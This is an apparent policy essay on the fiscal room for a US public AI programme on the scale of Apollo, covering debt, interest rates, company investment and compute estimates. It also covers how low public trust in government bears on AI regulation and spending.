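The American economy will produce about $31.9 trillion in 2026, so a public AI programme that took 0.4 per cent of GDP, as Apollo and the Manhattan Project each did at their peak, would cost about $128 billion a year. The federal government borrowed more than fifteen times that much in its last fiscal year. Borrowing on that scale could mean that there is no money left for the programme, or that another $128 billion would make little difference. Whether the budget has room depends on the interest rate lenders charge, what Congress would cut or tax, and how much the money could buy when private companies already spend far more.

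### The American budget in 2026

*The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Congressional Budget Office, February 2026) projected a US federal deficit of $1.85 trillion, or 5.8 per cent of GDP, for the fiscal year ending in September, and federal debt of 101 per cent of GDP. Of $7.45 trillion in spending, $4.53 trillion would be mandatory and $1.04 trillion would be interest. Together these make up three quarters of the budget, and Congress doesn't vote on either from year to year. The remaining quarter would be $885 billion for defence and $996 billion for everything else that needs yearly approval.

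The year turned out worse than that. In February the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the government had to refund $145 billion, according to *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (Reuters, 2026). In August CBO raised its deficit forecast to $2.1 trillion (Fortune, 2026), and the final figure was $1.99 trillion. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reports that net interest came to $1.05 trillion, more than the government spent on defence. Some news stories give a figure of $1.36 trillion, but that is gross interest, which includes payments from one part of the government to another. The new fiscal year began with a deficit of $409 billion in October, $125 billion more than a year earlier, according to *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026).

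CBO expected debt to reach 120 per cent of GDP by 2036, well above the 1946 record. It assumed the government's ten-year borrowing rate would be about 4.1 per cent in 2026, but by October the rate was above 5 per cent. Ma cites an estimate by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, that interest would reach $2.8 trillion a year if rates stayed about a percentage point above CBO's forecast. Ma dates this to the end of the decade, but it seems to be for 2036, because the committee puts it at 5.9 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $47 trillion, CBO's projection for that year.

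### Debt in other countries

The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (April 2026) puts world public debt at just under 94 per cent of GDP in 2025 and forecasts that it will reach 100 per cent by 2029. The IMF's forecasts vary considerably by country. They count every level of government, so they show a higher American debt than the Congressional Budget Office's figures do.

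| | Deficit in 2026, share of GDP | Debt in 2026, share of GDP | Debt in 2031, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5% | 126% | 142% |
| China | 8.2% | 107% | 127% |
| Britain | 3.9% | 104% | 103% |
| France | 4.9% | 118% | 121% |
| Germany | 3.8% | 65% | 74% |
| Low-income developing countries | 3.5% | 47% | 44% |

The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, have the largest deficits in the table and the fastest-growing debts. The IMF notes that China's figures leave out some public borrowing that IMF staff count elsewhere, so China's actual position is weaker than those figures suggest.

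By October, budget results for the year were worse than the IMF had expected six months earlier, and most countries were looking to spend more, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). A new AI programme would have to compete with rising demands for spending on defence, energy security and ageing populations.

Debt can strain a government's budget even when it is small relative to GDP. The poorest countries' debt averages less than half of GDP, but interest takes over 15 per cent of their tax revenue, up from about 9 per cent in the 2010s, because they collect little tax and pay high rates. Their economies are also small. A programme of 0.4 per cent of GDP would give Kenya roughly half a billion dollars a year, a small fraction of the price of a frontier computing cluster. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so most states' economies are too small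 to pay for frontier training even without debt.

### How much a programme would add to the debt

Economists describe the path of a government's debt with a short formula. Let *d* be debt as a share of GDP, *p* the primary deficit (the deficit before interest, also as a share of GDP), *r* the average interest rate on the debt and *g* the growth of GDP including inflation. Each year,

change in *d* ≈ *p* + (*r* − *g*) × *d*

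CBO's figures for 2027 imply a primary deficit (*p*) of 2.3 per cent of GDP, an average interest rate (*r*) of about 3.5 per cent, economic growth (*g*) of about 4.4 per cent and a ratio of debt to GDP (*d*) close to 1. Because growth exceeds the interest rate, the debt ratio would fall by about 0.9 points without a primary deficit. The deficit adds 2.3 points, so the ratio rises by about 1.4. An AI programme of 0.4 per cent of GDP would increase that rise to about 1.8 points. A one-point increase in the average interest rate would add a further point a year, two and a half times as much as the programme.

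The government is fairly exposed to a rise in interest rates. Ma reports that about a third of the debt, more than $10 trillion, falls due within twelve months, partly because the Treasury has been borrowing for shorter periods. One extra percentage point of interest on $10 trillion would add $100 billion a year, most of the cost of the AI programme.

A five-year programme at $128 billion a year would add $640 billion to the debt, or 2 per cent of today's GDP. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, taxpayers would owe $32 billion a year in interest for as long as the debt remained. A programme that stayed at 0.4 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $2 trillion including interest. Congress's 2025 tax and spending law added more than twice as much, $4.7 trillion, to projected deficits over ten years, according to CBO (2026). The Supreme Court's tariff ruling alone added $2 trillion before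 the president began to replace the lost tariffs, CBO's director said in Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion* (2026).

Congress could borrow for a programme on Apollo's scale, and it has recently borrowed much more for other purposes. But each of those decisions has made further borrowing harder.

### How lenders might react

New borrowing can also raise the rate the government pays on its other debt. CBO economists estimated in 2019 that each extra percentage point in the ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term interest rates by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. A five-year AI programme that added two points would then raise rates by 0.04 to 0.06 points. On $32 trillion of debt, that would add $13 billion to $19 billion a year in interest once the government had refinanced all of it. This would increase the programme's interest bill by about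 half, a noticeable but manageable cost.

That estimate is an average, and lenders sometimes react abruptly. In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts. Interest rates on its bonds jumped within days, the central bank had to buy bonds, and ministers withdrew most of the plan within weeks. Britain's debt was lower then, relative to its economy, than America's is now. The United States has an advantage because investors around the world hold its bonds as a safe asset, but nobody knows how much borrowing that advantage can support. Morningstar's *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (2026) quotes the IMF's head of fiscal affairs as saying that "tipping points are unknown."

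Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, report that long-term US interest rates have become more sensitive to projected government debt in recent years. They also found that ten-year rates in the Group of Seven rich democracies rose by more than a percentage point between February and September, to their highest level in nearly two decades. The causes they list include the demand for investment and the faster growth that investors expect from AI. So the AI boom is already making it more expensive for governments to borrow, even if it later raises their tax revenue.

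Lenders' reaction probably also depends on how a programme is designed. The British plan alarmed them partly because the government had offered no way to pay for it. A fixed budget with an end date and a tax to fund it should worry them less than an open-ended promise to keep up with the AI companies.

### What Congress would have to cut or tax

If Congress refused to borrow more, an AI programme would compete for money almost entirely with other discretionary spending. A programme of $128 billion equals 13 per cent of all discretionary spending outside defence and is more than one and a half times the size of the $81 billion bill that includes CAISI's budget. Fitting it under the present total would mean closing or shrinking many other programmes that have defenders in Congress. CBO expects non-defence discretionary spending to fall from 3.1 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 2.4 per cent in 2036,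 so an AI programme that kept its share of GDP would take up about a sixth of that spending by then.

Moving the programme into the defence budget would not help much, because $128 billion is 14 per cent of that budget. Paying for it by taxing companies would mean collecting nearly a third more than the $404 billion that CBO expected the corporate income tax to raise in 2026.

Congress can also provide money outside the yearly bills. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly over five years. It is probably the best recent precedent for a public AI programme, because it passed when federal debt was already nearly as large as the economy and the country wasn't at war. Both parties voted for it because they were worried about dependence on Taiwanese chips and competition with China. But it provided only about a twelfth as much per year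 as an AI programme would get with Apollo's share of GDP. Its main purpose was to subsidise private factories, whose owners put in most of the capital and lobbied for the law. A state laboratory that competed with AI companies would have fewer companies lobbying for it.

CAISI's budget, about a thousandth of 1 per cent of discretionary spending outside defence, is too small for any of these constraints to matter.

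### Company spending and the size of a public programme

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to their October guidance, compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone plans $220 billion. Even Meta, which plans the least at $135 billion to $145 billion, would spend more than the programme's $128 billion yearly budget. The four companies together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the programme's yearly budget in about eight weeks.

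The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because their totals include warehouses, offices and computers that serve ordinary business customers, many of them abroad, and because the four compete with one another. A government that put $128 billion a year into one training project would still have one of the largest in the world, but its chip orders would raise prices for itself and everyone else.

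Berg and Ho (2025) made the best-known estimate of how large a model such a project could train in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025. They imagined a US government project that pools the private sector's AI computing and spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They assumed ample political support and investment, and asked what the physical limits would be.

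One of their two methods starts from the budget. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8 per cent of GDP, which they put at $244 billion a year today. They suppose that the project spends this much for three years, that 80 per cent of it buys hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, using a less precise form of arithmetic that doubles that speed. This gives a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Their other method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and supposes that the project gets most of the chips. It gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations.

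Berg and Ho arrived at a figure of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and some two years ahead of the existing trend. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. The United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They concluded that power would be less of an obstacle than chips. This conclusion depends on chips becoming 40 per cent more energy-efficient every year. If the project used 27 million actual H100s instead, they would draw about 34 gigawatts.

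The headline figure also requires about twice the spending of a 0.4 per cent programme, or control of the companies' chips. By the budget method, the 0.4 per cent programme's $128 billion a year would yield roughly 6 × 10^28 operations over three years, still enough for a training run nearly 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

Unlike in July 2025, a state programme with NASA's old share of the economy would not outspend the private sector. At $244 billion a year, it would spend $732 billion over three years, about what the four technology companies are investing in 2026 alone. No project has begun, and three years of purchases starting in 2027 would end in late 2029, when Berg and Ho's own trend would have produced training runs as large as the project's anyway. The size of the largest run is also a weaker indicator of who has the best model than it was, because recent gains haven't come from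 training scale alone.

Berg and Ho's point about consolidation has held up better than the rest of their argument. They estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five, even with no new money. A government could do that only by persuading or compelling the companies, so it would need legal authority more than a large budget.

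### What public money buys now

The US government's main effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to speed up research by using AI with the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and data. The mission began without a defined budget. The $5 billion pledged in July 2026 partly fills that gap and is meant to pay for research awards, scientific data sets and facilities. Even if agencies spent it all in one year, it would be 4 per cent of a $128 billion programme.

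The pledge also mostly moves existing money. Kovac reports that the funds will come from the current budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls. This is a small example of the competition within discretionary spending, with AI gaining money that other sciences lose. At the hearing where the president's science adviser described the pledge, legislators asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, and he said he wasn't aware of the details. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. If that happens, fewer experts will help judge what the government's AI money should buy.

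The NSF leads a separate programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, models and data provided by agencies and companies. In 2023 an official task force proposed that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The four technology companies now invest that much in little more than a day. The NSF has run the programme as a much smaller pilot since 2024, and in September 2026 launched a centre to widen researchers' access to computing power (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

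Britain made a more coherent plan with less money. Its 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That includes a twentyfold expansion of public computing for research and £240 million for UK AISI. The review also offered up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Spread over three years, the £2 billion would come to under £700 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of GDP. A programme that took the same share of GDP as Apollo would cost Britain about £12 billion a year, while the IMF expects the country to more than halve its deficit by 2031.

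The European Union has chosen to concentrate on computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it later spoke of building up to five. Governments and private investors are to share the cost. Five sites would hold about half a million chips, which would greatly help European researchers and start-ups but provide well under a tenth of the computing power in Berg and Ho's project, even if each chip matched three H100s. The plan also depends on member states with very different finances. Germany can borrow for a site much more easily than France can, so the sites may go to the countries that can fund them rather than to those where they would be most useful.

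China's central government invests through state funds. The third phase of its semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. These funds can hold shares for many years and don't need a yearly vote from a sceptical legislature. Local governments are in a much weaker position. They used to raise much of their money by selling land, but the property slump cut that income and left them with their debts. In November 2024 Beijing let them replace 10 trillion yuan of off-the-books debt with official bonds, which lowers their interest payments but doesn't cancel the debt. Cities that compete to build data centres may therefore be adding to debts the central government will have to deal with later. China can probably keep financing the projects it cares about most, but its high total public investment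 overstates what local governments can afford.

### Lending, guarantees, tax relief and shares

A government can support AI without paying the full cost from its budget. It can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, cut their taxes, or buy stakes in them.

**Loans and guarantees** look cheap because of how the budget records them. Since 1990 American agencies have had to record the expected lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee when they make it, instead of the amount at stake. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of borrowing for data centres, with a 10 per cent chance that the borrowers default and lenders recover 40 per cent of their money. The expected cost is

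0.10 × 0.60 × $100 billion = $6 billion

The government could support $100 billion of construction with $6 billion from Congress, or less if the borrowers paid a fee. This method works well for thousands of small loans that fail independently, such as mortgages in normal times. Data centres are likely to fail together, because they depend on the same demand for AI and because their chips lose value quickly. The actual bill would then almost always be close to either nothing or $60 billion, rather than the $6 billion set aside.

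The government also gains little when a loan goes well. In 2009 the Energy Department backed a $535 million loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt two years later. In 2010 the department lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it in 2013. Taxpayers bore nearly all of the loss on Solyndra but received only principal and interest from Tesla, with no share of the later rise in its value. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that a government guarantee could make chips easier to finance, then said the company wasn't seeking one.

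**Tax relief** requires even less of officials, who don't have to choose projects. The 2025 reconciliation act lets companies in every industry deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once. At the corporate rate of 21 per cent, a company that buys $100 billion of servers can reduce its tax by $21 billion in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule it would deduct a fifth of the cost in that year and save about $4 billion. The government recovers most of the $17 billion difference later, when the company has no deductions left, if the company is still profitable. Until then the government has to borrow the money, and in return it gets no access to the servers and no influence over what the company trains on them.

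Buying shares in companies gives taxpayers part of any gains. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. This needed no new appropriation, because Congress had already provided the money for semiconductors and Intel had expected to receive it as grants. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained very little control. A month earlier the Defense Department agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed a minimum price for its products for ten years. If market prices stay low, that guarantee could cost more than the shares did.

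Shareholdings are also less useful as a source of funds than their value implies. The $70 billion stake that OpenAI has suggested would pay for little more than six months of a programme costing $128 billion a year. The government would have to sell the shares to get the money, and selling so many at once would lower their price.

All four methods make the public finances depend more on how well AI companies do. If the boom ended badly, the government's shares would lose value, lenders would call on its guarantees, and companies with no profits would never pay the tax they had postponed. Revenue from taxes on profits and stock market gains would fall in the same year. A programme that Congress paid for openly would cost more at the start, but its cost would not rise when tax revenue fell.

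## Whether low trust in government stops it from acting

Congress can borrow for an AI programme if enough of its members want to, but they answer to voters, most of whom distrust the federal government. Trust is close to the lowest level pollsters have recorded. Low trust doesn't necessarily stop the government from acting on frontier AI, though. Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, and Congress has passed some of its most expensive laws when trust was low.

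### The long decline in the United States

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how much of the time they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". It was 73 per cent in 1958 and 77 per cent in 1964. It fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, to 36 per cent in 1974, and reached 25 per cent in October 1980. It partly recovered in the 1980s and rose sharply to 60 per cent just after the attacks of September 2001. By September 2025 it was 17 per cent, with only 2 per cent answering "just about always".

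This measure is demanding because it counts people who trust the government only some of the time as distrusting it. Other questions give higher figures. Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025) found that 33 per cent said they trusted the federal government in spring 2025. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* found that 38 per cent trusted it to handle domestic problems and 45 per cent to handle international ones. Even polls that ask the same question can differ widely. Two that Bell dates to the same week of October 2008 put trust at 17 and 31 per cent, so a change of a few points means little.

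Polls show more clearly that trust in the US federal government is falling than how low it is. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports that Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in all three branches, were at record lows in October 2026. The Daily Beast reports that a Fox News poll in June found that 25 per cent trusted the federal government, the lowest figure in that series.

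People who distrust "the government" often like particular parts of it. Atske (2026), in *How Americans View Federal Agencies*, found that Americans view eight of 12 federal agencies more favourably than unfavourably. The National Weather Service, which is part of the Commerce Department, as CAISI is, was viewed favourably by 72 per cent and unfavourably by 13 per cent. For the Internal Revenue Service, the figures were 37 and 46 per cent. An AI agency's reputation would therefore depend partly on what people saw it do, and the national figure for trust in government is a poor predictor of it.

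### How answers follow the party in power

Much of the change in trust in these surveys has little to do with how well officials do their work. Between May 2024 and September 2025, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust fell from 35 to 9 per cent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 per cent among Republicans. These changes partly offset each other, so the national figure fell only from 22 to 17 per cent. Bell finds the same pattern since the 1970s, with supporters of the president's party trusting the government more. The Partnership for Public Service recorded an even larger rise among Republicans, from 10 to 42 per cent in a year.

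An agency that needs ten years to build up expertise will probably serve presidents of both parties, and each time the party in power changes, a different part of the public will lose confidence in it. This is a reason to give an agency that supervises AI some independence from the president, though independence also makes it harder for voters to correct a bad agency.

Emergencies can raise trust quickly. It nearly doubled between January and October 2001, although the government had hardly become more competent. A frightening AI incident might do the same, which would support Aschenbrenner's prediction that governments find the means when they see a threat. But in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, trust reached only 27 per cent. The share of Democrats who trusted a Republican-led government was 52 per cent in October 2001 but only 18 per cent in April 2020.

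### What Congress has done when trust was low

Low trust in government has not stopped Congress from passing expensive laws since 2007. The trust figures in this table come from the polls in Bell's series closest in date to each law.

| Law | Share who trusted Washington | What Congress agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, October 2008 | 17% and 31% in two polls | Up to $700 billion to support the financial system |
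| Affordable Care Act, March 2010 | 22% | A large expansion of health insurance |
| Covid relief, March 2020 | 27% | About $2.2 trillion |
| CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | 20% | $52.7 billion for semiconductors |
| Tax and spending law, July 2025 | 17% | $4.7 trillion in added deficits over ten years |

Low trust doesn't make large laws impossible, but a list of laws that passed leaves out any that distrust prevented. President Clinton's health plan failed in 1994, when about a fifth of Americans trusted the federal government, and the political scientist Marc Hetherington argues that distrust helped to defeat it. Two of the five laws were also responses to emergencies, and the 2025 law cut taxes, which requires little trust from the people who benefit. The CHIPS Act is the closest of the five to an AI programme, but it was much smaller than Apollo, which went ahead without majority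 support in polls at the time.

### Trust in government on AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how confident they were that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Of these, 67 per cent had little or no confidence, up from 62 per cent in 2024. That share fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The government lost some expertise over this period, which could explain part of the overall rise but not why Republicans became more confident, so many respondents were probably judging the president.

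Later polls asked about politicians directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31 per cent approved in September of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

Most Americans still want the government to do more to regulate AI, despite these doubts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey, begun on the same day as Pew's, in which 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, but they were more likely to think it had done too little (77 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans).

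Demand for regulation appeared stronger by October. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in which 76 per cent of respondents, and 68 per cent of Republicans, said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

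In the October survey, 59 per cent of Americans said they did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 78 per cent said that the government regulated data centres too little. At least 37 per cent must have given both answers, since 59 + 78 − 100 = 37.

It is easy to tell a pollster that one wants regulation, but few people vote on the issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 21 per cent named AI, while 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. AI's share had tripled since December 2025, so politicians have more reason to act than they did then, but a member of Congress who ignores the issue still runs only a modest risk.

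### Europe and other countries

Low trust is common elsewhere too. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 30 countries in 2023 and found that 39 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 44 per cent had little or none. In Britain, the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey found that only 12 per cent trusted governments to put the nation's interests above their party's at least most of the time. That question sets a higher bar than the American one, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but trust in Britain is low. The British government still gives its AI testing body about eight times as much money as the American one gets, so low trust can't be the main reason for CAISI's small budget.

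Britons are also distrustful but want rules. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

In the median country of a 25-country Pew survey in 2025, 55 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44 per cent trusting and 47 per cent distrusting, a less negative result than in Pew's February 2026 survey, which gave respondents different answer options. The median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

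The same EU law on AI applies to Greece and to countries whose citizens trust their governments far more. A government with low public trust can therefore adopt strict rules by joining other countries, although its own officials still have to do part of the enforcement.

Chinese citizens report very high trust in their government, but some may not feel free to say otherwise. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) used a method that lets people in China express an opinion without revealing it individually, and found support for the government roughly 25 percentage points lower than when people were asked directly. International rankings of trust are therefore weak evidence of whether China's government has more real consent for its AI policy than other governments have for theirs.

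### Why people who distrust government may want more of it

Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), try to explain why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. They build a model of a society in which some people are "civic" and others are not. Everyone can start a business, whose output is worth between 0 and 1, or a half on average. An uncivic owner also does damage worth *e* to the rest of society, for example through pollution, and *e* is greater than 1. Let α be the share of people who are civic. Leaving out a tiny bonus for civic owners, the value of business to society without regulation is

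*A* = 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*

Regulation means that an owner needs an official's permission. Officials can't tell good owners from bad ones, so honest officials refuse everybody. Dishonest officials sell permission, and the most profitable bribe for them is 1/2. Civic owners refuse to pay, and uncivic owners pay only if their business is worth more than the bribe. The value of business is then

*R* = (1 − α)²(3/4 − *e*)/2

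where 3/4 is the average output of the businesses that pay. Suppose that *e* is 2. If 90 per cent of people are civic, *A* is 0.3 and *R* is slightly below zero, so society does better without regulation. If nobody is civic, *A* is −1.5 and *R* is about −0.6. Every official in that society is corrupt, and regulation still prevents more than half of the loss because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses out. With these numbers, voters should want regulation once more than about 27 per cent of people are uncivic.

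In the model, regulation also increases distrust. People who expect to live among corrupt officials learn to pay and take bribes, so a society can settle into either high trust and little regulation or low trust and heavy regulation.

Aghion and colleagues use evidence from up to 57 countries. Distrust of other people explains about a third of the variation between countries in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. They also compare individuals within countries, using more than 60,000 answers. On a ten-point scale of how much responsibility government should take, people with no confidence in major companies score 0.2 points higher than others, and people who distrust strangers score 0.16 points higher. Having no confidence in civil servants makes no significant difference. In former communist countries, distrust of foreign companies raises the probability of preferring a planned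 economy by 8 percentage points, and distrust of the government raises it by 3 points.

These effects are real but small, and they don't establish that distrust causes the demand for regulation. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as "consistent with, if not proving" that claim. To prove it, they would need to find something that changes trust and affects regulation only through trust, and they found nothing suitable. A country's legal tradition, for example, may affect both trust and regulation directly. The correlation between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries.

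They also tested whether regulation affects trust, using the end of communism, when governments gave up control of the economy very quickly. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in formerly communist countries than in rich democracies, which fits the model. But distrust of companies and of other people did not rise significantly more, and so much else changed in the 1990s that it is hard to attribute the result to deregulation.

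American opinion on AI partly fits the theory. In the survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all on data centres, while 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Pew Research Center found that more people doubted that the government would regulate AI well (67 per cent) than doubted that companies would develop it responsibly (59 per cent). This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because a voter can expect regulation to work badly and still prefer it to none.

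The model fits bans on AI development better than it fits safety testing. Its corrupt officials are useful only because the rule they administer keeps businesses out. A ban on training large models might still stop some dangerous work even if mediocre officials enforced it. A testing office captured by companies or politicians might approve everything and give the public only false reassurance. People who distrust officials may therefore have good reason to prefer crude bans to systems that rely on officials' judgement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated.

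### Trust and support for spending

Companies bear most of the cost of regulation, but taxpayers have to fund a public AI programme, and political scientists have found more reason to think that distrust matters when taxpayers pay. Hetherington's *Why Trust Matters* (2005) uses decades of American election surveys to argue that people need to trust the government when it asks them to make a sacrifice. They will support a programme that benefits them whether or not they trust the officials who run it, but they are more reluctant to pay for programmes that mainly help others, such as aid to the poor, when they think the government will waste the money.

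Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, extended the argument from material sacrifices to ideological ones. Supporting more public spending goes against a conservative's principles but not a liberal's. Rudolph and Evans analysed surveys over time and across individuals, and found that trust affected support for spending much more among conservatives than among liberals, both for programmes that benefit almost everyone and for those that redistribute money.

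Both studies compare people with different levels of trust, who also differ in other ways that surveys measure badly, so the comparison could overstate the effect of trust. *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton 2020) reports three survey experiments designed to avoid this problem. People read randomly assigned material about political corruption, which greatly changed their trust in government. Their support for redistribution barely changed, and the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiments didn't test support for AI policy, and reading a short article can't reproduce the effect of a lifetime of distrust, but they are stronger evidence about cause and effect than the two earlier studies.

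If Hetherington is right about sacrifice, distrust is a much better argument against a state-run AI project than against a larger testing office. CAISI's $10 million comes to about 3 cents for each American. A state-run project costing $128 billion a year would come to about $375 each, and many people would doubt that they were getting anything for it.

Rudolph and Evans's result also suggests that a Republican president might find it easier than a Democrat to win public support for an expensive AI programme, because conservatives trust the government more when their own party runs it. The president would still need Congress. Hetherington and Rudolph (2015) argue in *Why Washington Won't Work* that when opposition supporters have almost no trust in the government, their representatives have little reason to compromise with it. Democrats' trust in the government was 9 per cent in September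 2025, the lowest that Bell records for them. But the parties can agree on AI when they want similar things, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws.

### Taxes, recruitment, compliance and official findings

No study has measured how distrust affects people's willingness to pay tax for AI oversight, so the case for an effect rests on analogy. The effect on tax collection is probably small in a rich country, because compliance depends more on good records than on goodwill. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1 per cent of income from wages, on which employers withhold tax, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports to the agency. Collecting a tax on large AI companies, which keep audited accounts, would depend even less on public trust in government. Distrust could matter more when Congress decides whether to impose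 a tax at all.

The case that distrust hurts recruitment is weaker. General surveys don't show whether AI researchers avoid public jobs because they distrust the government, and the public thinks better of civil servants than of the government. The Partnership for Public Service found that 49 per cent of Americans trusted civil servants and 23 per cent did not. UK AISI has hired researchers from leading AI companies even though few people in the UK trust politicians. In the same American survey, however, the share of Republicans who said that presidents should be able to fire civil servants for any reason rose from 37 to 60 per cent in a year. This is more worrying for recruitment, because a specialist who can earn far more at an AI company has less reason to accept a government salary if the job isn't secure.

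There is some direct evidence on compliance from AI, but it concerns companies and communities more than the general public. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave companies that hand over models for testing a reason to be careful, though a law requiring access would make their trust matter less. Local consent matters when a government wants to build computing centres. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 49 per cent opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 per cent supported one. A state project would face much of the same opposition, and distrust of the national government on data centres suggests public ownership would do little to reduce it.

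The best evidence on how trust affects ordinary people's compliance comes from the Covid pandemic. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another more. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent. Covid rules required billions of people to change how they lived, whereas most rules for frontier AI apply to a few companies, so trust in government should matter less for AI.

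Low trust looks most harmful to people's belief in official findings. Torres (2026), in *State of the Facts 2026*, reports that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell from 26 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2026 for health care, and from 25 to 15 per cent for jobs and unemployment. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. None of these questions asked about tests of AI models, so they apply to CAISI only by analogy. The analogy is close because a warning about a model would also be official information on a technical subject that most people can't check for themselves.

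Navigator Research asked Americans to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48 per cent. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration had 33 per cent, AI companies had 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list. An agency could gain some of the experts' credibility by letting them repeat its tests and publish what they find. This is more important for CAISI because the White House influences it, and Democrats in particular may otherwise dismiss a reassuring report.

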